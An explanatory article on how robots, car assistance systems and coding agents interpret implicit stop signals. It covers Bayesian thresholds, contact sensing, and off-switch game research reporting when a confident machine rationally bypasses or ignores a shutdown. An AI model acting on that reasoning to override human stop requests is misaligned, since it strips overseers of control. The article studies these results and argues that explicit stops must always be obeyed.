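# Implicit and nonverbal stop signals: how autonomous systems read interruptions, overrides and corrections

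## What counts as a stop signal when nobody says stop

A stop signal is any human act that is evidence the person wants a machine to stop all or part of what it is doing. Many machines have a control for this, such as the red emergency-stop button on factory equipment, but people often push the machine, take hold of its controls, speak, type, or undo its work instead. Designers have to decide in advance how the machine should respond to these acts. The problem arises with any machine that carries out a task near someone who can interfere with it, such as industrial robots, cars with steering assistance, aircraft autopilots and, more recently, software agents that write code.

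A worker and a robot arm are assembling a gearbox at the same bench. The arm swings across to fetch a bolt, and the worker pushes it aside with a palm. Something may be wrong, in which case all movement should stop. The worker could also be objecting only to the arm's path, and the arm should fetch the bolt by another route. Or the worker may have just wanted a screwdriver that lay behind the arm, and nothing needs to stop for longer than a second.

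Suppose an assistance system is keeping a car in its lane on a motorway, at a steady distance from the car in front, and the driver tugs the wheel to the left. If the driver is avoiding a pothole, the system should yield and then resume steering. If the driver is leaving the lane for good, it should stop steering, but it is still unclear whether it should also stop controlling the speed.

A programmer asks a coding agent to tidy up a project, then starts typing a message while the agent is editing files. The message may be a complaint about the open file, an extra request for later, or a question that requires no change. The agent has to decide whether to keep editing before it knows which.

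### Explicit and implicit, verbal and nonverbal

An explicit stop is a command or control whose agreed meaning is "stop". The emergency-stop button is the model case. Under ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international standard for emergency stops, a single human action triggers the stop, the function is available at all times, and it overrides the machine's other functions. An implicit stop signal is an act with no agreed meaning of "stop", so the machine has to infer from the act and its circumstances that the person wants it to stop. All three scenes above involve implicit stop signals.

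Campos and Adorno (2024), in *A study on the effects of mixed explicit and implicit communications*, note that some researchers separate explicit from implicit signals by intention. These researchers count pointing as explicit because it is deliberate, and eye gaze as implicit because it only accompanies behaviour. That test works poorly when people exaggerate a facial expression because they know somebody is watching. Campos and Adorno ask instead whether the receiver can interpret the signal directly or has to infer its meaning. Their test is more useful for stop signals, because the worker's shove is as deliberate as pressing a button, but the receiver still has to infer what it means.

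"Implicit" is also distinct from "nonverbal", though the two are easy to confuse. *Nonverbal cues in human-robot interaction* (Urakami and Seaborn, 2022) defines nonverbal communication as communication without words, though it includes utterances such as "uh" and "ah". The term describes a signal's form, not how its meaning is determined. A traffic officer's raised arm is nonverbal but explicit, because the United Nations' *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968) recommends that national law give the gesture the meaning "attention, stop". A programmer who types "hmm, that's the old folder" has used words, and although none of them means "stop", an agent that is rewriting that folder should stop.

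The same act can be an explicit stop signal for one thing and an implicit one for another. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a manual mode in which the company's coding agent asks before it edits a file or runs a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). A programmer who answers "no" to a command has explicitly stopped it, but the agent has to infer whether to drop the plan behind it too.

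Two other terms, override and correction, overlap with these. An override is human input that takes precedence over the machine's output, though the machine may stay on, as when a driver's pull on the wheel overpowers the steering assistance. A correction changes the machine's behaviour or output directly, such as by moving a robot arm or editing a file that an agent has just written. Either may also be a stop signal, but many are not. For example, a driver who steers round a pothole has overridden the system but may still be content with it.

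### Channels and degrees of intent

The channel through which an act reaches the machine determines which sensors or software could detect it. The examples below show, for each channel, acts that a machine might easily mistake for a stop signal.

| Channel | Explicit stop | Implicit stop signal | Similar act with no wish to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touch | Pressing the emergency-stop button | Pushing a robot arm away | Brushing the arm while reaching past it |
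| Vehicle controls | Switching the assistance off | Turning the wheel against the assistance | Shifting one's grip on the wheel |
| Speech and gesture | Saying "stop"; an officer's raised arm | Gasping, or backing away | Stepping back to let a colleague pass |
| Text and keys | Typing "stop", or pressing a cancel key | "Hmm, that's the old folder" | "When you're done, add a test" |
| Edits to output | A "no" to a proposed edit, for that edit only | Undoing what the agent has just changed | Fixing a spelling mistake in the same file |

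The channels also differ in how sharply a signal begins. A typed message arrives all at once when the user presses Enter. Urakami and Seaborn observe that nonverbal cues flow into one another without such clear boundaries, which makes it hard to isolate a gesture from the movement around it. A push on a robot arm builds up over a fraction of a second, so a controller has to either respond before the push is complete or lose time waiting.

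Intent is separate from the channel. The worker at the bench may push the arm to stop it, may push it aside to reach the screwdriver, or may have stumbled into it. A machine can't ignore acts just because nobody addressed them to it. Somebody who flinches away from a moving arm doesn't intend to communicate anything, but the flinch is still some evidence that they want the arm to stop. Urakami and Seaborn count as a nonverbal cue any stimulus to which the receiver assigns meaning, whether or not the sender meant it. They are mostly concerned with robots as senders and people as receivers, but the definition works equally well with the roles reversed. The meaning can still be uncertain, and in their example a person moving away from a robot may be uninterested, afraid, surprised, or finished with the interaction.

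People can also trigger explicit controls by accident. Someone who bumps an emergency-stop button with an elbow sends a clear stop signal without meaning to. Factories accept this because a machine that delayed stopping to check whether the press was deliberate would be worse.

### Driver assistance and automated driving

How a car should interpret a tug on the wheel depends on who is driving, which is not always obvious with modern systems. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering standards body SAE International, is the usual reference and defines six levels. At Level 0 the person does all the driving, perhaps with warnings or momentary emergency braking. A Level 1 feature takes sustained control of either steering or speed, and a Level 2 feature takes sustained control of both while the driver watches the road and supervises.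 SAE International calls Levels 1 and 2 driver support.

At Level 3 and above, the system performs the entire driving task while engaged, which is called automated driving. A Level 3 system still needs a person ready to take over on request. A Level 4 system can bring the car to a safe state by itself within a limited domain, such as motorways or a mapped district, and a Level 5 system has no such limits. The level applies to the feature in use, so one car can operate at different levels during a single trip. Under these definitions, a driver who neglects the road while a Level 1 feature is engaged is still the driver.

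SAE International assigns technical roles and leaves legal ones to the law. For driver support, legal responsibility is covered by *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), a set of vehicle approval rules from the UN's Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). It applies to systems that assist with steering and speed together, treats them as Level 2, and keeps the driver responsible throughout. In June 2026, a UNECE forum approved the first global regulations for automated driving systems, which handle all driving tasks, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

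SAE International expects systems at Levels 1 to 3 to disengage immediately when the user asks. At Levels 4 and 5 the person in the car is a passenger, and the system may delay disengaging until someone is driving or the car has reached a safe state, for example by pulling over. The case for yielding is much stronger with driver support, because the person holding the wheel is responsible for the car.

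Some critics think the boundary is becoming harder for drivers to see. The campaign group ETSC, in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules*, objects that newer UN rules let drivers take their hands off the wheel while the law holds them fully responsible for what the car does. Hands-off driving would also make touch harder to interpret, because a driver who puts a hand back on the wheel after several minutes may be taking over or only resting it there.

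### Inside a coding agent

A coding agent consists mainly of a language model, which takes in and produces text, and a harness, the software that runs commands, edits files and passes the user's messages to the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the two work together in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, the conversation so far and the user's new request, and sends it to the model. The model then either writes a message to the user or requests a tool call, which is one action for the harness to carry out, such as listing the files in a folder. After a tool call, the harness adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model writes a message without requesting another tool call.

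A turn is everything the agent does between a user's message and the point when control returns to the user. Bolin says a single turn could include hundreds of tool calls.

Typing at an agent differs from pushing a robot arm because the model receives new information only when the harness sends it a prompt. A message typed while a command is running has to wait, and the designers of the harness decide for how long. In Claude Code, pressing Escape is an explicit stop. It cancels the running tool call and leaves the agent waiting for an instruction, unless the user already has messages in the queue, in which case the harness sends those next. Typing a correction and pressing Enter lets the agent keep working. If tool calls are running, the harness queues the message and sends it to the model as soon as they finish, within the same turn. Sending the model a message during a turn without ending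 the turn is known as steering.

The programmer in the opening scene has begun to type but has not yet pressed Enter, so the typing has had no effect yet. Even once the message is in the queue, it cannot stop the current tool call. If that call is overwriting the wrong files, the correction will arrive after the damage is done. Pressing Escape would have been better, but the programmer would have needed to know already that the matter was urgent.

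When a file that the model read earlier changes on disk, Claude Code adds a note to the conversation, so the agent can notice the edit. But the programmer may have made it because the agent's whole approach was wrong, or because a comma was missing.

### False stops, missed stops and scope

A false stop is a halt the person did not want, and a missed stop is a failure to halt when the person wanted one. The consequences of each depend on the setting. A robot arm that freezes whenever someone brushes past it wastes a few seconds each time, while a car that brakes for no reason endangers the traffic behind it. A missed stop may injure someone's hand or ruin an afternoon's work. Designers can usually reduce one error only by accepting more of the other.

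Both errors can occur in the same response, because a signal seldom applies to everything the machine is doing. The scope of a signal is the part of the activity that the person means to stop, which may be one action, one subtask, one control channel, or everything. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real users' interactions with coding agents, includes a session in which a user asked for an update to a README, the file that introduces a software project. The agent began running installation commands instead. The user interrupted it and repeated the original request word for word. The installation had to stop, but the request for the README still stood. Dropping the whole job would have been a false stop, and continuing the installation while editing the README would have been a missed stop.

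Traffic law specifies the scope of each stop signal. Under the 1968 convention, an officer's raised arm requires all road users to stop, except drivers who can no longer do so safely and drivers already in an intersection. A swinging red light stops only the road users towards whom the officer directs it. UNECE's rules for driver assistance treat each control separately. Braking harder than the system overrides its control of speed, and steering overrides its control of direction. This makes the car predictable but does not establish what the driver wanted. A driver who grabs the wheel after losing faith in the whole system may be surprised to find the car still controlling its own speed.

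The scope can be narrower still in written instructions. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026), a paper on agents that carry out tasks on websites, distinguishes three kinds of message that a user might send partway through a task. An addition supplies further details or requirements, a revision corrects a mistake in the first request, and a retraction removes some of that request's details or constraints. An addition may cancel nothing. A retraction is a partial cancellation, which withdraws part of a task and leaves the rest in place. An agent that responds to a retraction by halting everything has misunderstood it about as badly as one that ignores it.

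### From signal to response

A system must go through six stages to get from a person's act to a sensible response. An error at an early stage carries through to the later ones. For example, a machine that misjudges the scope of a stop signal may halt smoothly but will still halt the wrong thing.

1. Detect: register that the person has done something, through a force sensor, a steering sensor, a microphone, a camera or the harness.
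2. Interpret: estimate whether the act expresses a wish to stop, or is an accident or a request for something else.
3. Find the scope: work out which action, subtask or control channel the person wants to stop.
4. Halt: stop that part without creating a new danger, such as a dropped load or a half-written file.
5. Resume: decide whether to continue, when, and whether the person has to agree first.
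6. Learn: decide whether the signal should change future behaviour, or concerned only this bolt, this pothole or this folder.

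## How an act becomes evidence that someone wants a stop

Suppose a coding agent's harness sends it the user's first keypress instead of waiting for Enter. How much the keypress should raise the agent's estimate that the user wants a stop depends on how often users want one at such moments and how much more often they press a key when they want one than when they don't.

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, combines the two. Write S for "the person wants a stop" and E for the act:

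P(S | E) = P(E | S) · P(S) / [P(E | S) · P(S) + P(E | not S) · P(not S)]

P(S) is the prior, the probability before the act that the user wants a stop. P(E | S) and P(E | not S) are the likelihoods, how often people act this way when they do and don't want a stop. Suppose the prior is 0.01, and users press a key with probability 0.6 when they want a stop and 0.1 when they don't. Out of 1,000 moments, users want a stop in 10 and press a key in 6 of those. In the other 990, they press a key 99 times. So 6 of the 105 keypresses come from users who want a stop, a probability of about 0.057.

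The keypress makes it almost six times as likely that the person wants a stop, but it is still unlikely that they do. Whether the agent should pause depends on what it is about to do.

### When to pause

Let p be the probability that the person wants a stop, Cp the cost of a false stop and Cc the cost of a missed stop. Pausing has an expected cost of (1 − p) · Cp, because it costs something only if the person didn't want it. Carrying on has an expected cost of p · Cc. Pausing is cheaper when

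p > Cp / (Cp + Cc)

If the agent is about to delete files that nobody can recover, the designer might score the harm of a missed stop at 100 and of a false stop at 2. The threshold is then 2/102, or about 0.02, so a 0.057 probability that the user wants a stop is enough, and the agent should pause. If the agent is making an edit that the user can undo with one key, a missed stop might score only 1, with a false stop still at 2. The threshold rises to 2/3, or about 0.67, so the agent should carry on after the same keypress from the same user.

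Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* sets out this kind of threshold for LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and offered to put meetings in the calendar. Horvitz started from four utilities, one for each combination of whether the program acts and whether the user wants it to. Each of the two costs above is the difference between two of these utilities.

LookOut did nothing when the probability that the user wanted help was low, acted when it was high and asked the user when it was in between. In a university lecture, Mutlu labels these options act, ask and wait. Suppose that asking settles the matter but distracts the user, a loss of 0.5. Before the deletion, carrying on has an expected loss of 5.7 and pausing about 1.9, so asking is best. For the edit, carrying on has an expected loss of less than 0.06, so asking isn't worth the interruption. If the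 user didn't reply, LookOut withdrew after a delay that depended on how likely it was that the user wanted help. An agent that asks about a deletion also needs a default for when the user doesn't reply, and that default must be to leave the files alone.

### When halting is itself dangerous

The threshold assumes that a halt the person wanted costs nothing. That is roughly true of a coding agent between tool calls and plainly false of a car in the middle lane of a motorway. Let h be the danger of halting there, whether or not the driver wanted it. A wanted halt now costs h, an unwanted one costs Cp + h, and the threshold becomes

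p > (Cp + h) / (Cp + Cc)

With Cp = 2, Cc = 100 and h = 40, the threshold rises from 0.02 to 0.41. Once h reaches Cc, the threshold is 1 and the car should never stop in its lane, however likely it is that the driver wants it to.

The car should still respond to the driver. Suppose a tug on the wheel also leaves a probability of 0.057 that the driver wants the assistance to end. Carrying on has an expected loss of 5.7, and halting about 42. The car can also yield the steering and keep moving, which might mean a loss of 1 if the driver wanted nothing and 5 if the driver wanted the whole system off. The expected loss is then about 1.2, by far the lowest of the three. With more than two responses available, the threshold is no longer enough, and the designer has to compare the expected loss of each. SAE International allows Level 4 and 5 systems to delay disengaging until the car is safe, which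 makes sense for the same reason.

### Acts as choices

The likelihoods of 0.6 and 0.1 were invented. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer a way to derive such numbers from what the person would gain by acting. They treat any human act as a choice from a set of options, often one that nobody has spelled out, and assume that people choose better options more often than worse ones. In its simpler form, their formula for the probability that a person chooses option c is

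P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′)))

where the sum runs over every option c′ in the set C. The function ψ, which they call the grounding, translates an option into the robot behaviour that would follow from it. The reward r is a score for how good that behaviour is by the person's own standards. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option: at zero the choice is random, and at very large values the person almost always picks the best.

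The simplest case is switching a robot off. The person can either press "off", which corresponds to the robot's movement so far followed by standing still, or do nothing, which corresponds to the rest of the planned movement. With β set to 1, the formula gives a probability of 0.88 that the person switches the robot off if stopping is better by 2 units of reward, and 0.12 if it is worse by 2 units. The person is therefore about seven times as likely to press the switch in the first case as in the second, which is close to the ratio of six in the keypress example.

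The robot can then use Bayes' rule to update its estimate of the reward function, so it learns something about why the person intervened as well as whether to stop. Jeon and colleagues treat corrections the same way. When someone pushes a robot arm, the options are all the displacements the person could have given it. Doing nothing is also an option, so on this account a person who stays silent has chosen to let the robot continue.

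The signals a person could have given but didn't can narrow the scope of the one they gave. In an example from the paper, a robot that stands still has complied with the instruction "Do not go into the water", but someone who wanted it to stand still would have said so. Similarly, a programmer who types "not that folder" could have typed "stop" but didn't, which is evidence that they want the rest of the task to continue.

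People also choose between kinds of intervention. Jeon and colleagues simulated a robot crossing a grid towards a goal while avoiding lava, and a person who could correct its path or switch it off. When every available correction ran through lava, the person tended to switch the robot off, and a robot that considered the rejected corrections became more confident that lava was bad. When the person corrected the path although the off switch was available, the robot learned that reaching the goal mattered.

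This inference goes wrong if the person never weighed the alternatives. In a further simulation, robots that assumed such weighing formed badly distorted beliefs when the simulated person picked the kind of feedback at random. Real users may choose more randomly than designers expect. Someone who presses Escape in Claude Code may not know that a typed message would have reached the agent without ending its turn, in which case pressing Escape doesn't show that they preferred it to typing. A worker who flinches from a robot arm hasn't chosen between options at all. The formula can still describe how often people flinch when an arm comes too close, but the flinch isn't evidence of a considered preference.

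### Why an uncertain machine gains from an off switch

A machine built to maximise a fixed score has a reason to continue even if it works out that somebody wants it to stop, because it can't add to its score once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when this reason disappears.

In the game, a robot is considering an action worth U to a human. U may be negative, and the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act at once, bypassing the human, for a payoff of U. It can switch itself off for a payoff of 0. Or it can propose the action and wait, and the human then either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot aims to maximise the human's payoff.

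Suppose the human is rational and allows the action exactly when U is at least 0. Waiting then yields U when U is positive and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is E[max(U, 0)]. Without waiting, the best the robot can do is the larger of E[U] and 0. Call the difference Δ:

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

Let G be the expected gain from the good cases, E[max(U, 0)], and L the expected loss from the bad ones, E[max(−U, 0)]. Then E[U] = G − L, and Δ is the smaller of G and L. Neither can be negative, so waiting is never worse than the alternatives. If the robot assigns some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative, waiting is strictly better, because the human allows the action in the good cases and stops it in the bad ones.

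Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, uses an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. An assistant called Rob can book an expensive hotel for Alice immediately or ask her first. Rob's estimate of the booking's value to her is spread evenly between −40 and 60, so booking immediately is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, Alice agrees with probability 0.6, and a booking she agrees to is worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. The gain of 8 is the expected loss that Alice prevents by refusing.

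### When the person errs or the machine is too sure

The result needs a person whose decision tracks the value of the action. If the human's response had nothing to do with U, like a lightning strike on the power supply, waiting could never beat the better of acting and switching off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also analysed the cases in between, using a human who makes mistakes, mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting is

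Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human lets the action go ahead, and π′(U) is how steeply that probability rises as the action gets better. C is the event that the human overrules what the robot would have done on its best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because the human's decision carries information, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if such overruling were random. A robot that is certain has σ = 0 and gains nothing by waiting for the human's decision, so any chance of a human mistake is a reason to bypass the switch. In the paper's example, a car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler a big red off switch, because the car's task is clear and the toddler's judgement is poor.

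Later work removed some of the special assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the analysis to any pattern of belief and error, and *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proved that a robot dealing with a human of limited rationality will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that if designers make a robot less certain than its evidence warrants, it produces less value for its owner, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

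Neth shows that even a small error rate can make asking worse than acting. If Rob is more confident than in the earlier example, with an estimate spread between −10 and 90, booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5. But if Alice's answer misrepresents her preference with probability ε, because Rob mishears her or she isn't honest with herself, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε. Rob then does better by booking without asking once ε passes about 1.2 per cent. In the earlier example, where he was less confident, he would keep asking until about 31 per cent of the answers were wrong.

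Implicit stop signals are much less reliable than a spoken yes or no. In the keypress example, a tenth of the users who did not want a stop pressed a key anyway. A machine with modest confidence can defer to signals that noisy, but a very confident one would have reason to disregard most of them. Neth also distinguishes deferring from listening. When Rob is confident enough, Rob loses nothing by hearing Alice's answer, as long as Rob can book anyway.

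Knowledge that the person lacks can have a similar effect. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that has code for deleting files. Only the user knows which version of the operating system is running, and only the assistant knows which version the code suits. Code for the new version crashes the computer if it runs on the old one, while code for the old version fails harmlessly on the new one. If the assistant always asks before running the code, the pair can average a payoff of at most 1. If it asks only about code for the new version and runs code for the old version without asking, they average 1.75. The assistant therefore does better by sometimes bypassing the off switch, even though the user in this game is perfectly rational.

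### Should the machine obey?

If people make mistakes, a machine that works out what they want might serve them better than one that does as they say. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) proved a version of this in *Should Robots be Obedient?* In their model, a person gives an order at each step, usually but not always the best one, and the robot may follow it or not. A robot that infers the person's preferences from all the orders so far and acts on its estimate does at least as well on average as one that follows every order, and strictly better overall if the person is less than perfectly rational. It also becomes less obedient as it learns, until it follows only the orders that are best for the person.

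The proof assumes that the robot has the right model of what people care about. Milli and colleagues tested this in simulations in which ten features of an action determined its value. Robots whose models included irrelevant extra features were more obedient than they needed to be, but still did better than robots that followed every order. Robots whose models lacked some of the real features disobeyed too often, and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Similarly, a coding agent whose model omits the user's concern for a file's history would be too likely to go ahead with a rewrite when the user objects.

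Their remedy is a trial period in which the robot obeys, say, the first ten orders and checks after each whether an estimate based on that order alone would have led it to do the same thing. If the two often disagree, the model is missing something and the robot stays obedient. They conclude that robots should eventually decide when to obey, but for now should err on the side of obedience.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, replied that both papers rely on the part of the machine most likely to be faulty. Carey's example is a system with a 10 per cent chance of a sign error in its reward function. In half of those cases the error leads to a loss of 50, while the most that anyone can gain is 2, so the person's expected payoff is negative whatever orders they give. Adding a shutdown instruction doesn't help, because the faulty system calculates that ignoring it is better.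 If the designers hard-code the response to the instruction, the person can get an expected payoff of 0.9, provided the system cannot avoid the situations in which the instruction applies.

The trial period can fail as well. If the system's model treats a good action and a bad one as the same, the system will appear to predict the person's orders perfectly, pass its own check, and then choose the bad action every time. If the good action was shutting down, the system will never shut down again. Carey argues for a small separate module, simple enough to verify, that carries out shutdown commands even when the rest of the system is wrong.

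Neth's objection supports the same conclusion. The off-switch game was attractive because it is hard for designers to specify what people want. But once signals can mislead, the machine's deference depends on its prior beliefs about what people want, and those are probably just as hard to get right.

These replies are convincing for explicit stops. An emergency-stop button should work without any inference about whether the person meant it. Implicit signals still require inference, because they have no agreed meaning that a module could obey literally. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) allows for shutdown requests that don't involve a button, and for the right response to vary with the circumstances. A sensible approach is to let a system infer stops that nobody explicitly commanded, but never let it use inference to cancel an explicit command to stop.

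### Where the numbers come from

LookOut learned its probabilities from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar and half not. A designer could train a stop detector the same way, on recorded acts labelled by whether the person turned out to want a stop, but would then need to correct for the even split. Training on equal numbers of wanted and unwanted stops sets the prior at 0.5, so the detector would give a 0.86 probability that the keypress means the user wants a stop. If the true prior is 0.01, the probability is only 0.057. An agent that used the uncorrected 0.86 would pause for every keypress, even during edits that the user could easily undo.

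Labels are a harder problem because the log records a wanted stop only when the user acts, for example by pressing Escape and typing a complaint. If the user notices a mistake too late, or decides that interrupting isn't worth the trouble, the log records nothing and the missed stop counts as approval.

The agent doesn't always need precise likelihoods. Before the irreversible deletion, it should pause as long as a keypress is at least about twice as likely from someone who wants a stop as from someone who doesn't, and the example assumed six times. Combining evidence from several acts is riskier. Jeon and colleagues multiply the acts' likelihoods, which is correct only if the acts are independent once the person's preferences are fixed. Keypresses aren't, since someone who has typed one letter will probably type another whatever the message is about. Treating four keypresses as independent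 would raise the probability that the user wants a stop from 0.01 to 0.93, even if the user had only typed "also".

Habits also differ between people. One programmer types notes while the agent works, and so presses a key half the time even when they don't want a stop. Another rarely touches the keyboard except to object, and presses a key only one time in a hundred when they don't want a stop. If both press a key with probability 0.6 when they do want a stop, the probability that a keypress means they want one is about 0.012 for the first programmer and 0.38 for the second. The agent should go ahead with the deletion for the first and pause for the second. An average would describe neither programmer, so a system needs to start with population figures and adjust them for each user.

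Milli and colleagues found that a robot that picks whichever preferences best fit the orders takes the same actions even if it misjudges how error-prone the person is. This holds only when people differ just in how often they slip, in the way the model describes, so it doesn't cover the two programmers, whose keypresses mean different things. The people in these tests were also simulated, so the results show how the methods behave when the model of the human is right or wrong in a known way, but not how well any of the models fits a real user.

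### Silence

Under the choice model, a person who could have stopped the machine and didn't has given evidence of approval. The strength of that evidence depends almost entirely on whether the person was watching.

Suppose a user would want to stop one in five of an agent's plans. When watching, the user objects to 90 per cent of those plans and 5 per cent of the rest, so silence from a watching user lowers the probability that a plan is unwanted from 20 per cent to about 2.6 per cent. If the user is at the screen only a tenth of the time, silence lowers it only to 18.6 per cent. Further silence adds little, because a user who is away will probably still be away a minute later.

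The off-switch game assumes that the human always oversees the machine. *The Oversight Game* (2025), a later model, lets the human choose whether to oversee it and includes the original game as the special case in which the human always does. When nobody is watching, proposing an action and waiting for an objection has the same result as acting without asking. For example, an agent that announces a deletion and waits ten seconds for an objection will still delete the files.

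A watching person's silence may not mean approval if they can't tell what the machine is about to do. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023) points out that people who teach a robot often don't know what it has learned or how it will behave. Someone who has seen a robot arm insert one chair leg correctly may say nothing as it reaches for the next, without having approved of what it will do.

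*Human Control* (2023) tests whether a vigilant human would request shutdown, which is stricter than checking whether anyone has objected. It proves that a machine that learns people's preferences can pass this test, but under demanding conditions, including that the machine knows everything the human has observed and that the human never requests an unnecessary shutdown. A coding agent can't meet those conditions, but it can still consider what an attentive user would say about the next command, and it can avoid counting an absent user's silence as an answer. With the figures used earlier, even a watching user's silence leaves a 2.6 per cent chance that the deletion is unwanted, above the 2 per cent threshold. The agent should therefore wait for a yes before deleting the files, but it can make the reversible edit without one.

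## Telling a deliberate push from an accidental touch

When the worker at the gearbox bench pushes the robot arm aside, the arm detects only a change in the load on its joints. The load would also change if the worker's hip bumped the arm, the gripper caught on the bench, or the bolt were heavier than expected. The arm has a fraction of a second to distinguish these causes.

*Robot Collisions* (Haddadin, De Luca and Albu-Schäffer, 2017), the standard survey of the subject, divides the handling of a contact into steps. The robot first detects the contact, locates it and estimates its force, which requires only a physical model of the arm. It then classifies the contact, for example as accidental or intentional, and reacts. Classification and reaction depend on context, including the task and what the person is doing.

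### Sensing contact without a skin

Touch-sensitive skin would detect contact directly, but covering a whole robot in it is expensive. Many robot arms instead detect contact through their joints. The controller uses the torque (turning force) each motor applies and a model of the arm's weight and inertia to predict how the arm should move. If the arm moves differently, something outside is probably pushing it.

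A direct comparison of expected and actual torque needs the acceleration of each joint. Robots typically measure only position, and calculating acceleration from position amplifies the sensor noise. The momentum observer avoids this by tracking the arm's momentum, which depends only on position and speed:

r(t) = K · [p(t) − p(0) − ∫₀ᵗ (τ − β + r) ds]

The result, r, gives the estimated external torque on each joint. The momentum p equals M(q) · q̇, where q is the joint angles, q̇ the joint speeds and M(q) the arm's inertia in that pose. τ is the motor torque. The term β = g(q) − C(q, q̇)ᵀ · q̇ accounts for gravity, g(q), and for the forces that the moving links exert on one another, which the matrix C describes (ᵀ marks its transpose). K is a gain that the designer sets for each joint, t is the current time, and s runs over the time since the observer started.

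The integral adds up the momentum that the arm should have gained, so the bracket holds whatever the model can't explain. Feeding r back into the integral makes the estimate settle at the true value during a steady push. If the model is exact and friction is negligible, r follows the true external torque τₑ according to

dr/dt = K · (τₑ − r)

The estimate therefore lags the push by roughly 1/K seconds. A larger K shortens the lag but lets in more noise. On the lightweight arm that Haddadin and colleagues tested, practical values of K ranged from 25 to 75 per second, which gives a lag of 13 to 40 milliseconds.

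Real models are never exact, so r is rarely zero even when nobody is touching the arm. Haddadin and colleagues set the threshold by recording r during movements without contact, taking the largest value and adding a safety margin. Suppose K is 50 and someone pushes steadily 40 cm from a joint with a threshold of 4 newton metres. A push of 25 newtons, about the weight of 2.5 kg, exerts 10 newton metres and crosses the threshold after 10 milliseconds. A push of 12.5 newtons takes 32 milliseconds. A push of 7.5 newtons never crosses it, so if the person meant the arm to stop, the system misses the signal without ever assessing intent.

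A filter that keeps only rapid changes can pick up lighter impacts, because errors in the model mostly vary slowly. But it also discards the slow, gentle pushes a careful person might use to stop a robot arm. Haddadin and colleagues suggest running several filters in parallel.

In one test, the arm struck a crash-test dummy's head at 2 metres per second. The contact lasted about 10 milliseconds, and the observer detected the collision about 5 milliseconds after it began. The delay arose mainly because the arm's joints flex before their sensors register the blow. Detection this fast can't prevent the first impact, but it can limit what happens next. In another test, a person blocked the moving arm with a hand, and the arm came to rest in about 200 milliseconds. The thresholds in that test, set at 5 per cent of each joint's maximum torque, produced no false alarms anywhere in the workspace.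 KUKA and Franka Emika have since built the method into commercial arms.

### Finding the place and the force

A push on one link loads the joints between that link and the base, but none further out, so the outermost joint with a reading above its threshold identifies the link that somebody touched. If the contact is a push without any twisting, the readings can also give the line along which the force acts, and the contact point is where this line meets the arm's surface. Haddadin and colleagues hung a 1 kg weight at six places near the end of a stationary arm, and their estimates of the contact point were off by 0.4 to 1.2 cm.

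The method works less well near the base. Fully describing a contact takes six components, three of force and three of torque, but a touch on the fourth link disturbs at most four joints, which is too few to determine all six. Joint readings alone also can't separate two hands pushing at once, or reveal any force that the arm's structure carries without loading a joint.

They also don't show what is pushing. In another test, the arm carried a 2.4 kg mass that its controller did not account for, and the observer correctly estimated a steady downward force of about 24 newtons. A hand resting on the gripper could produce the same reading.

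### What separates a push from a bump

An accidental collision may be a better reason for a robot arm to stop than a deliberate push, which isn't necessarily a stop signal. Someone whose hand the arm has just struck wants it to back off. Telling the two kinds of contact apart is still useful because they call for different responses.

Duration and frequency are the easiest features to measure. A collision with something hard produces a sharp, rapidly changing spike in force, while a hand guiding a robot arm usually produces a force that builds slowly and lasts. But deliberate taps are also short, and someone trapped between the arm and a wall produces a long, steady force by accident. Haddadin and colleagues warn that simply stopping the robot can leave it blocking or constraining the person.

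The location of contact helps distinguish a deliberate push from an accidental touch, because people tend to guide a robot arm by its gripper but bump into whichever part is in the way. Location is not reliable enough to use alone.

The contact a robot should expect depends on its task. An arm wiping a table should meet resistance, and an arm holding out a cup should expect a pull on it. Frese, Zube and Frey (2020), in *Workspace monitoring and planning for safe mobile manipulation*, use a robot's record of its current step to distinguish intended from unintended contact. In Bayesian terms, the step sets the prior, so the same pull can count as a request for the cup during a handover and as a snagged sleeve at any other time. The prior will be misleading if the robot has the step wrong.

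### Why one force threshold is not enough

The measured force depends on the robot as well as the person. According to *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026), even a robot that looks compliant can produce harmful loads through its speed, its inertia or a narrow point of contact. An accidental brush against a fast arm can therefore register a larger force than a deliberate push on a slow one. In that case, a force threshold high enough to exclude the brush would also exclude the push.

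When a robot hands someone an object, the person's grip is an implicit signal to let go. The robot should release the object once the person has a firm grasp, but not when a hand merely touches it. Li, Shao and Hsu (2026), in *Active Contact Sensing for Robust Robot-to-Human Object Handover*, compared three rules for when to release. The simplest opened the gripper at any force above 1 newton. Another waited until the person was lifting at least 80 per cent of the object's weight, with a minimum of 0.5 newtons for light objects.

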